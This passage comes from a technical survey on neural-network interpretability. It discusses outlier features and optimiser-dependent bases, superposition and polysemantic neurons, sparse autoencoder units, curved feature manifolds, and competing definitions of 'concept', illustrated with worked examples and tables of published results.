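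Elhage and colleagues, however, found that a typical layer in a 200-million-parameter model of that width had between 20 and 60 dimensions with extreme values. They measured how much a few entries dominate a vector using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. Kurtosis should be about 3 for a vector in a random orientation, but it was far higher for the model's vectors. After a random rotation, the same vectors had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so something must have aligned the extreme values with the stored axes.

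Most normalisation layers multiply each dimension by its own learned gain. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is harmless because their models normalise the residual stream only when a layer reads from it, so the gains can be folded into that layer's reading matrix. Folding removes the separate gains from the trained network's equations, but during training each gain can still strengthen or mute a single axis, and directions that aren't axes have no gain of their own.

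The claim that the network's computation doesn't single out any axes in the residual stream is too strong for BERT, the model that much of the early neuron research studied. BERT normalises after each addition, so the gains multiply the stream itself and not just the copy that a layer reads. Unless all the gains in a layer are equal, the rotated network would need an operation that BERT's architecture doesn't have.

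Gains cannot fully explain the extreme values, which remained when Elhage and colleagues trained a model with one gain for the entire vector. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compares several kinds of normalisation and reports the highest kurtosis for one with no trainable weights.

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the problem rotates the steps in the same way. Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. On the first step, this moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount.

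Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ignoring the sign and the learning rate, Adam's first step is (1, 1). If we store the weights in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam's step becomes (1, −1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), so the direction of Adam's step depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the squaring, which does not commute with rotation. Adam is unaffected only by reordering the axes and flipping their signs, whereas gradient descent and Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts the weight matrix as a whole, are unaffected by any rotation. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys in each head. The two copies stayed equivalent under gradient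 descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 per cent. Adam therefore depends on the axes even in components where the architecture does not single any out, although this does not show that features line up with those axes.

Elhage and colleagues looked for the source of the extreme values by placing a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers during training. The model performed just as well. The extreme values disappeared from the stream's own axes but appeared in the axes that the layers' weights used. When each layer had a different rotation, the extreme values nearly vanished. This suggested that the source was tied to the axes in which the weights are stored. The Adam optimizer was the strongest remaining candidate, though the researchers did not consider the question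 settled.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, some with OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates each gradient into a fixed random basis, applies Adam's scaling there, and rotates the step back. They also modified softmax, the function that computes attention weights, so that a head could attend to nothing.

| Normalisation gains | Optimiser | Softmax | Kurtosis |
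|---|---|---|---|
| One per dimension | Adam | modified | 230.4 |
| Single | Adam | modified | 140.0 |
| Single | Gradient descent with momentum | modified | 5.0 |
| Single | OrthoAdam | modified | 3.0 |
| One per dimension | OrthoAdam | modified | 380.9 |
| Single | OrthoAdam | ordinary | 323.0 |

The second, third and fourth rows are good evidence that Adam can cause extreme values, although the gradient-descent model trained for eight times as long. But the fifth row shows that removing Adam's preference isn't enough to prevent them if each dimension has its own gain. In this set-up, either Adam or the separate gains alone could produce extreme values. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes both the optimiser and the normalisation to prevent them.

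The last row is more puzzling, because softmax acts on attention scores, not on the dimensions of the stream. The first token may account for much of the result. In a smaller model that Kaul and colleagues trained with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 261 on the first token and 10.6 on the others.

Transformers may also use extreme values to rescale the rest of a vector, as *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues. For example, if a vector has 768 entries of size 1 and one of them grows to 100, RMSNorm shrinks the others to about 0.27. When the paper's experiments added a learned scaling step before normalisation in a large model, the persistently high dimension disappeared and the peak activation fell from 1,960 to 988.

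Rescaling alone doesn't explain why the outlier sits on an axis, since a large component in any direction would shrink the rest equally. Per-dimension gains could explain it, because they can suppress an outlier after it has rescaled the other components, but only if it lies along an axis.

These findings make it harder to apply the restrictive view by deciding which axes are neurons from the component alone. Elhage and colleagues define a privileged basis in terms of the architecture. If we extend their definitions to anything that sets the axes apart, a residual dimension might qualify in a model trained with Adam but not in the same architecture trained with Muon and a single gain.

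Even then, an axis can be special without representing a concept. Kaul and colleagues found that the same dimensions had extreme values whatever the input, and suspect that these dimensions are by-products of the optimiser and represent no meaningful feature. It takes a separate measurement to tell whether the less extreme axes carry more meaning than random directions.

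## The directional view: the unit is a direction or larger structure, not an axis

Researchers can still study what a vector represents even if its stored axes are arbitrary, but they have to stop reading it one axis at a time. After the 45-degree turn in the eight-word example, neither dimension fired on the past-tense verbs alone, but those verbs still lay in one direction from the origin, halfway between the positive *a′* axis and the negative *b′* axis. A *direction* is a line through activation space, usually a weighted mix of many output dimensions. Rotating the network's weights turns the direction along with the vectors, so its match with a word group doesn't depend on which axes the network uses to store them.

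Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed *distributed representations*, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each concept and each unit takes part in many patterns. A *local* representation gives every concept its own unit. Ten on/off units can represent ten concepts locally, but they can form 1,023 patterns with at least one unit on. When two concepts occur together in a distributed representation, however, their patterns overlap and may be hard to separate. Neuroscientists similarly dispute whether single cells carry meaning or whether only the joint activity of many cells, called a *population code*, does.

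### Neurons that respond to several concepts

If a network uses distributed representations, its individual units often respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if its activations are large for at least two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations affects the behaviour associated with both. If a neuron activated strongly on Korean text, but changing its activation there did not affect how the model handled Korean, Korean would not count as one of those concepts.

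Dimension *a′* in the rotated example passes this test. Its value is 1.41 on both past-tense verbs and nouns. Suppose a later layer computes (*a′* − *b′*)/√2 to detect the past tense and (*a′* + *b′*)/√2 to detect nouns. Each result is 2 for words in its group and 0 for other words. Setting *a′* to zero cuts each result from 2 to 1 for words in its group, so the ablation weakens the later layer's response to both groups.

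### Three features in two dimensions

A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three that are 120 degrees apart:

past tense = (1, 0)

movement = (−0.5, 0.87)

law = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a network represents each word by adding up the directions of that word's features. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the word's vector with that feature's direction.

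| Word | Features | Stored vector | Past-tense reading | Movement reading | Law reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrote | past tense | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| walked | past tense, movement | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| extradited | all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| table | none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "wrote", the past-tense reading is correct, but the other two should be 0. These errors, called interference, are negative here, so a ReLU removes them. "Walked" is harder because each of its two features reads at half strength. The features of "extradited" can't be recovered because their three directions cancel, which gives it the same vector as "table".

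Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

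In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), Masip, van de Ven and colleagues use a measure of how much of a layer's space each feature has to itself. If φᵢ is the vector for feature *i*, its allocated capacity is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and a later layer can read it perfectly. Each of the three features above has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so together they use up exactly two dimensions.

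The trade-off is much better in spaces with many dimensions. As Elhage and colleagues note, the number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model with thousands of dimensions could in principle store far more features than it has dimensions, with little interference between any two.

Superposition makes some polysemanticity unavoidable. Two axes cannot line up with three feature directions, however we rotate the plane, so at least one axis must carry information about more than one feature.

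### Why polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition

The inference does not work in reverse. In the rotated eight-word example, *a′* is polysemantic even though the two dimensions hold only two features, which are at right angles and have a capacity of 1 each. It is polysemantic because the axes are rotated 45 degrees from the features. Rotating them back would produce one past-tense neuron and one noun neuron, whereas no rotation could separate the three features in the previous example.

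An unlucky choice of axes is a less plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons in MLP activations, where the element-wise function fixes the axes. But Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can become polysemantic there too without superposition. They tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

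They explain this with a model that has a single on/off neuron. The data contain four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together, and each one determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly for A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because its loss is lower.

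This neuron stores one distinction, between "A or B" and "C or D". It does not store four features in one dimension, because nothing downstream can distinguish A from B. We could even say that it represents a single concept people have no word for, so the label "polysemantic" depends heavily on which concepts an observer finds unrelated.

Counting polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't measure superposition. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

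### From directions to candidate units

Elhage and colleagues' definition of superposition assumes that features are directions. The *linear representation hypothesis* makes this assumption explicit. If φ is the direction for a concept and h is an activation vector, the dot product φ · h approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting φ changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which linear features best represent every concept, from a weak version that applies only to some concepts.

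The hypothesis is only that the model represents concepts as directions, and the computation that detects them can be non-linear. Whether a passage is sarcastic, for example, may be a very complicated function of its words, but the result would still be represented as a direction. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect linear representations. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linear feature in a single step, while a non-linear feature would take more layers.

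Good evidence supports the weak version. Simple linear probes can detect many properties, and researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction. An early example was arithmetic on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to "queen".

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction with labelled examples. Finding directions without labels is the job of a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. An SAE approximates each activation vector x as

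x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction of length 1, and each f is a number that measures how strongly that direction is present. The SAE computes the f values from x with a matrix, a constant and a ReLU, so they are never negative. In this study, n ranged from 512 to 131,072.

During training, the SAE minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero. As Barez and colleagues explain, the directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every f tiny and every d very long, without making the description any sparser.

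Each f is the activation of one *SAE unit*, and each d is that unit's direction in the original model. To label a unit, researchers typically show a language model texts on which the unit is active and ask for a description. They then score the description by how well the language model can use it to predict the unit's activations on other texts.

Steering gives a separate check. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" unit to five times its maximum activation. Before the change, when asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model recommended walking. Afterward, it recommended walking across the bridge.

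### Concepts that don't fit on a line

Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly than the linear hypothesis does, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure can be a direction, a plane or a curve.

Days of the week show why a concept might need more than one direction. Suppose the seven days are represented by vectors evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Along the direction of Monday's vector, Monday has the value 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday have −0.22, and Thursday and Friday have −0.90. That direction cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Other directions can, but no single direction keeps all seven pairs of neighbouring days next to each other.

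In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues report that activations for the days of the week form a cycle in Llama 3.1 8B, and that those for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. The researchers wrote sentences that differed mainly in the value of one concept, such as the day or the temperature, and plotted the model's activations along the directions in which they varied most. They also moved activations step by step from the centre of one cluster to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The second experiment is more important because a curve in a plot might have no effect on what the model does.

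Karpathy and colleagues studied an earlier recurrent network in which a single cell tracked position in the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a transformer decides where to break lines and finds that its count of the characters in a line lies along a curve that winds through several dimensions. The unit in this case is the curve rather than a single neuron. No attention head's output varies enough to produce the whole curve, so many heads each contribute part of the curvature.

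The additive picture fits less well in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which studies how models represent the mean and standard deviation of a distribution. If these were independent features that added together, adding the shifts for a new mean and a new standard deviation to the original vector would give the vector for the new pair. The predicted vectors did not match the real ones. This rules out one simple way of combining the curves for mean and standard deviation, though a more flexible decomposition might still work.

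Some of the evidence depends on labels researchers supply. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) reports a two-dimensional surface for durations and starting days, and an arrangement of cities that follows latitude and longitude. But its method searches for a projection that reproduces distances the researcher specifies, so it could find some resemblance by chance. A comparison with a control task makes chance an unlikely explanation for the duration result.

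Multi-dimensional features may be a minority. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses autoencoders whose units can represent curved structures. In one layer of Qwen 3.5, much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. The most prominent concepts were often approximately linear, which is roughly consistent with the weak version of the linear hypothesis.

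The choice between directions and curves is also partly a choice of description. We could describe the circle of days with seven directions, one pointing at each day. A unit that took the dot product with Monday's direction and applied a threshold of 0.8 would fire only on Monday. Described this way, the two dimensions hold seven features in superposition, whereas treating the circle as one two-dimensional feature involves no superposition. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* treats discrete features and continuous curves as sometimes equivalent, but an analyst who has only the seven separate units may never notice that they form a circle.

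Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often make this worse. An SAE could represent a curve with a small group of units that are always active together, or divide it into short stretches with one unit for each. In practice, the SAEs mixed the two, with many redundant units that covered different amounts of the curve.

### How SAE units change

SAE units depend on choices made by whoever trains the SAE, and this should matter if the units are to replace neurons as the things that represent concepts.

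A larger SAE may *split* a unit into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a unit for "bank" that becomes separate units for investment banks and river banks. This split is an improvement, but splitting can also produce units that respond only to one particular token.

In *absorption*, a general unit fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific unit fires instead. A unit for words that start with S may not fire on "short", for example, because a unit for "short" also encodes its first letter. The three-feature example shows how the sparsity penalty encourages this. To reconstruct "walked" from the past-tense and movement directions, an SAE needs an activation of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2. But the vector for "walked" has a length of only 1, so a dedicated unit in that direction would bring the penalty down to 1. An SAE with a spare unit can therefore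 reduce its loss by learning "past-tense movement verbs" as a single unit. The past-tense unit then no longer fires on "walked", even though "walked" is a past-tense verb.

Retraining an SAE from a different random starting point also changes its units. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, that differed only in their random seed. They counted two units as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, meaning they were at most about 46 degrees apart. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but many units reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

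Barez and colleagues give a lower estimate, that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds. The figure will vary with the model, the size of the SAE and how similar two units must be to count as the same, and allowing them to differ by 46 degrees is generous.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, unstable units were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable units. Removing unstable units did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable units, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. The automatically generated descriptions of unstable units also mentioned substrings more often (38.9 per cent against 11.3 per cent) and phrases less often.

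Individual unstable units did not reappear, but as a group they tended to occupy the same region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE learns different axes for a shared subspace, which would be the rotation problem on a smaller scale. Bhalla and colleagues predict this for any concept that lies on a curve, since many sets of directions can describe the same curve equally well. However, the shared region is not very narrow. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable units spanned about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones.

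Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Leask and others, who found that an SAE's units vary with its size and concluded that the units are not "canonical units of analysis". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that training an SAE shows that one set of directions gives a sparse reconstruction of the activations, but not that it is the only set that would.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. For any SAE,

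x = reconstruction + error

and the error can contain information that the model uses but no SAE unit describes. Barez and colleagues report a severe test with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct the outputs of MLPs from sparse units in the same and earlier layers. When researchers replaced every MLP output in an 18-layer model with its reconstruction, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half the prompts. Errors can build up from layer to layer in this test, so it is harsher than replacing the activations at one point.

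Training ever larger SAEs might reduce the error, but it is unclear when to stop. The largest SAE Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million units, and the company's researchers believed a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger. Ronge and colleagues object that nobody has explained what would make a set complete.

### An SAE unit is a neuron in another network

An SAE unit is an output dimension of the SAE's hidden layer, so it is a neuron under Sajjad and colleagues' definition. It also meets the restrictive view's requirement of a privileged basis, since the SAE applies its ReLU to each unit separately. But the unit is part of the SAE, and the language model never computes its value.

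Researchers therefore still have to work out what the unit represents. They do this much as they would for an ordinary neuron, by reading the texts that activate the unit, comparing its activations with a description, and intervening, and they can make the same errors. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract and steer features, but the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. Some units, such as the coffee unit in their title, had odd activations, and units with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

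An SAE may still be worth training because, as Bricken and colleagues found, its units can be easier to interpret than the original neurons. But a label on an SAE unit needs as much evidence as a label on a neuron, plus some reason to think that the language model uses the unit's direction.

### Several meanings of "feature"

The directional view has made "feature" as ambiguous as "neuron". Joshi and colleagues list four uses in interpretability research: a single neuron, a linear direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a part of the network that helps to produce a particular behaviour). They themselves use the word for any subspace, meaningful or not. Barez and colleagues use it for a structure that predicts a concept and affects its expression, while Elhage and colleagues use it for a property of the input.

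These definitions disagree even about a case as simple as the past-tense direction in the rotated eight-word example.

| A feature is … | Is the past-tense direction a feature? |
|---|---|
| a single neuron | No, it lies between two axes |
| a linear direction that tracks some property | Yes |
| an element of an SAE's dictionary | Only if an SAE has learned it |
| a component of a circuit | Only if it helps to produce some behaviour |
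| any subspace | Yes, as is every other line through the origin |
| a structure that predicts and causally affects a concept | Only if changing it alters how the model handles the past tense |
| a property of the input | No, the feature is the past tense itself |

Elhage and colleagues had trouble deciding which properties of the input should count as features. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand are features, the definition excludes useful properties that people haven't yet discovered, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps a model predict how proteins fold. They tentatively defined features as properties that would reliably get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular. It also relies on single neurons, which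 directions were supposed to replace.

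## What a concept is: a labelled word group, a cluster found in the model, or any reusable information

Researchers use "concept" in at least four senses when they say that neurons, directions and SAE units represent concepts. It can mean a word group that annotators have labelled, a cluster of similar vectors inside the model, a function that gives every input a value, or any information that recurs across contexts. A neuron can match a concept in one sense but none in another.

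### Members and rules

The survey by Sajjad and colleagues takes its basic definition of a concept from information science, where concepts help people find documents that use different words from their search. *Concepts and Semantic Relations in Information Science* (Stock, 2010) defines a concept as a class of objects picked out by their properties.

The members of the class are the concept's *extension*, and the rule for membership is its *intension*. Stock illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" have the same extension, the planet Venus, but different intensions, because "Morning Star" means the last star visible in the morning sky and "Evening Star" means the first star visible in the evening sky.

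Stock allows intensions of this form:

x belongs to the concept if f₁(x) and f₂(x) and … and [g₁(x) or g₂(x) or …]

The part in brackets is for concepts whose members share no single property. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was games. Some have winners and losers, some are entertaining and some require skill, but no one set of properties covers them all.

The survey replaces Stock's objects with words. For Stock, the members of the concept *city* are cities, and words are only labels. "Autumn" and "fall" are two labels for one concept, while "Java" is a label for an island, a coffee and a programming language. In the survey, the members are the words "Rome" and "Paris". A neuron that responded to every mention of Paris, including "the French capital", would fit Stock's concept better than the survey's word group.

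The survey also requires a word group to be coherent with respect to a linguistic property, which limits the use of "or" in rules. Without some limit, any list of words would have a rule, such as "is 'walked' or is 'table' or is 'of'". Stock guards against this by saying that a concept should be coherent, at least within one field of knowledge and for a certain time.

### Word groups that annotators have labelled

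Claims about labelled word groups are easy to check, which is the best argument for using them as concepts. If someone reports a neuron for past-tense verbs, anyone with the same corpus can look up which words have that tag and count the mismatches with the neuron's activations. The label also comes with a rule for tagging new text.

Applying the rule by hand is slow, so researchers often train a classifier to do it. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) trained taggers for parts of speech, semantic tags, phrase positions and CCG categories, then ran them on news text. The taggers' accuracies were between 94.9 and 96.9 per cent. They were built on BERT, one of the models being studied. This overlap probably matters little at these accuracies, but the taggers' mistakes may follow BERT's own groupings.

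More seriously, a search through labelled groups can only find concepts that someone has already labelled. Part-of-speech tags, for example, have a single category for numbers, so a search using them cannot show whether a model treats percentages differently from sums of money.

### Clusters in the model's own vectors

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) first grouped BERT's vectors and then asked people what each group had in common.

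They started from 250,000 sentences of news, about 5 million tokens. Clustering 200,000 vectors with their method takes about 400 GB of memory, so they had to discard most of the text. They dropped function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 occurrences. Because determiners are function words, the method couldn't find a cluster of them, although they are among the categories that earlier work had traced to the fewest neurons.

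Each remaining occurrence has one vector per layer. The algorithm puts every occurrence in a cluster of its own and then repeatedly merges two clusters until 1,000 are left. At each step it chooses the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between the occurrences and the centres of their clusters. For clusters with *m* and *n* members whose centres are a distance *d* apart, the added amount is

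mn / (m + n) × d²

In the eight-word example, merging words at the same point doesn't increase the within-cluster sum of squares. These merges give three clusters: the past-tense verbs at (2, 0), the base forms at (0, 0) and the nouns at (0, 2). Merging the base forms with the past-tense verbs would increase the sum by 2 × 3 / 5 × 4 = 4.8. Merging the base forms with the nouns would also increase it by 4.8, and merging the past-tense verbs with the nouns would increase it by 12. If we ask for three clusters, "base forms" is a concept. If we ask for two, the algorithm has to break the tie, and the merged cluster is either "verbs" or "everything that isn't a past-tense verb".

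The procedure uses only distances between whole vectors, so rotating the vectors would leave every cluster unchanged. The clusters, which Dalvi and colleagues call *latent concepts*, therefore don't depend on the axes in which the network stores its vectors.

Three annotators then looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1 per cent) meaningful, and judged that 142 of 187 combinations of neighbouring clusters would form a meaningful larger group. Agreement between annotators was fairly good, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.61 for the first judgement and 0.64 for the second. The annotation produced 174 labels, 152 of them semantic.

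Some of these groups are the best evidence for taking concepts from the model's clusters instead of a predefined list. Dalvi and colleagues found separate but neighbouring clusters for decimals used as percentages and as sums of money. Other clusters separated land, sea and flying animals, and one put "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", an association that no standard tag set would include. People are good at finding patterns, so it would be useful to know how often annotators also find a theme in random groups of words.

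One limitation of the method is that it puts each occurrence of a word in exactly one of the 1,000 clusters, whereas an annotated word can belong to many labelled groups. An occurrence of "walked" might end up in a cluster of past-tense movement verbs. The tree of mergers can place that cluster within a larger cluster of past-tense verbs or one of movement verbs, but not both, because each cluster merges into only one larger cluster. The directional view handles this case more easily, since a vector can contain both a past-tense direction and a movement direction.

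### How closely the clusters match human categories

Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a human category if at least 90 per cent of its tokens belonged to that category. In BERT's last layer, 30 per cent of clusters matched a part of speech and 23 per cent matched a pattern of capitalisation. No other category in their comparison, which included semantic tags and CCG, reached 10 per cent.

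Sajjad and colleagues applied the same threshold to seven models and averaged the results over layers. They used 25,000 different words, with up to ten contexts each, and 1,000 clusters per layer. Their human categories were much the same as those of Dalvi and colleagues, including word endings and other shared strings of letters. They also repeated the comparison after merging fine tags into coarse ones, such as six verb tags into "verb".

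| Model | Match with any category, fine tags | With coarse tags | Match with a part of speech, fine tags | With coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |

The paper's matching formula divides the number of shared words by the size of the human category, but its examples show that the intended divisor is the size of the cluster. A cluster containing only "walked", "jumped" and "asked" therefore matches the past-tense verbs perfectly, even if the corpus contains 2,000 others and the cluster's IoU with that category is only 0.0015. A match shows that a category contains the cluster, which is much weaker than showing that the two are the same group.

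Small clusters also match easily. Sajjad and colleagues point out that a cluster of just "good" and "great" would count as a match with adjectives, and they chose 1,000 clusters partly to avoid many tiny ones. The high figures for the multilingual models are due in large part to spelling. These models split words into smaller pieces, and many of their clusters, especially in the lower layers, consist of words that share a string of letters with no particular meaning.

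The researchers interpret the increase in matches from fine to coarse tags as a sign that models learn a coarser hierarchy than linguists use. The increase alone is weak evidence for this, because merging categories can never reduce the number of matches. A tag set with only the tag "word" would match every cluster. But chance doesn't explain the matches themselves. If half the words in a corpus were nouns, a random cluster of 20 would contain at least 18 nouns only about once in 5,000 tries.

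Many of the remaining clusters combine several tags. One contains past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. In cased BERT, 13 per cent of clusters fit a single part-of-speech tag, and allowing combinations of two or three tags brings the total to 38 per cent. These combinations are concepts with an "or" in their intension, which Stock's definition permits. The percentages don't measure whether the combinations are coherent, which is a matter of judgement.

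### A learned list of concepts

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of occurrences, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a fixed list of code vectors, called a codebook. A small network maps each of the language model's vectors into the codebook's space, replaces the result with the nearest code vector, and approximately reconstructs the original from that code alone. After training, all the occurrences assigned to one code form a latent concept.

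This took about nine minutes and 2.5 GB of memory for 500,000 occurrences. Hierarchical clustering took about three and a half hours for 100,000 occurrences, used 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed on larger sets.

Yu and colleagues tested the concepts by subtracting, from the vector a model uses to make a classification, the component along the assigned concept's direction. They then measured how much the model's confidence changed. Their method produced the largest change in six of the nine comparisons they highlight. On toxic comments, it changed Llama 2's confidence by 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering. It changed the confidence of RoBERTa, an older model, by 0.466, slightly less than the two clustering methods did (0.481 and 0.483).

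They also compared their concepts with SAE units on news classification. Removing a codebook concept changed a Qwen model's confidence by 0.444, compared with 0.338 for an SAE concept. But the SAE was at a disadvantage because the comparison used only the most active unit for each token. An SAE describes a vector as a sum of several units, so removing one should leave much of the information in place.

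The codebook makes larger datasets practical, but it still assigns each occurrence to one concept. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the codebook's size affects how fine-grained the concepts are, so the researcher still decides in advance roughly how many concepts the model can have.

### Functions and sets of examples

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function c(x) that returns the probability that the concept is present in an input x, because a description such as "cat" is not a mathematical definition. A neuron is also a function of the input, f(x). Finding a neuron's concept then means choosing, from a set of candidates, the c most similar to f by a measure such as accuracy or IoU.

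This definition covers word groups as a special case, in which x is a word in its context and c(x) is always 0 or 1. It also applies to images, which the research group mainly studies, and treats directions and SAE units the same way as neurons. Its best feature is its generality, which lets researchers compare methods that seem quite different.

Somebody still has to supply the values of c. Nobody can write down the function for "cat", so researchers ask annotators or use another model to estimate the probability. If they use a model, the concept is in practice whatever that model detects. The result also depends on which candidates and inputs they use, as Yan and colleagues emphasise.

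An analyst can define a concept with examples instead of a rule. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced *concept activation vectors*, which are built from a set of inputs that show the concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a set of random inputs. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept's direction. Analysts can therefore study a concept that no corpus has labels for. Here a concept is an attribute whose meaning a person decides. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adopts the same definition from among several in use.

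The direction depends on both sets of examples. Suppose we want a past-tense direction in the eight-word example and give "walked", "jumped" and "asked" as positive examples. If the negative examples are "walk" and "jump", the direction is (1, 0), along dimension *a*, which is at right angles to the boundary that best separates the sets. If they are "table", "river" and "cat", the direction is (0.71, −0.71), which mixes "past tense" with "not a noun". Both boundaries separate their own examples perfectly, but "walk" and "jump" lie exactly on the second one.

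*ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes this as a general reliability problem and adds that the choice of layer can change the explanation. A few examples show only some of the things a concept applies to, and many different definitions of the concept fit them.

### Where word groups run into trouble

Ambiguous words are the most obvious difficulty. Suppose "bank" occurs ten times in a corpus, six of them in the financial sense, and "loan" occurs four times. A neuron fires on the six financial uses of "bank" and all four uses of "loan". If the concept is the pair of words "bank" and "loan", it covers 14 occurrences, and the neuron's IoU is 10/14, or 0.71. If the concept is those ten financial uses, the IoU is 1.

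Researchers can answer this objection by grouping occurrences of words instead of dictionary words. Latent concepts do this automatically because the model gives each occurrence its own vector. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), for example, the word "trump" appears in several clusters that reflect different uses. This works well, but researchers have to do it at every step. Sajjad and colleagues cluster occurrences, but their formula for matching clusters with human categories compares sets of unique words, which brings back some of the ambiguity.

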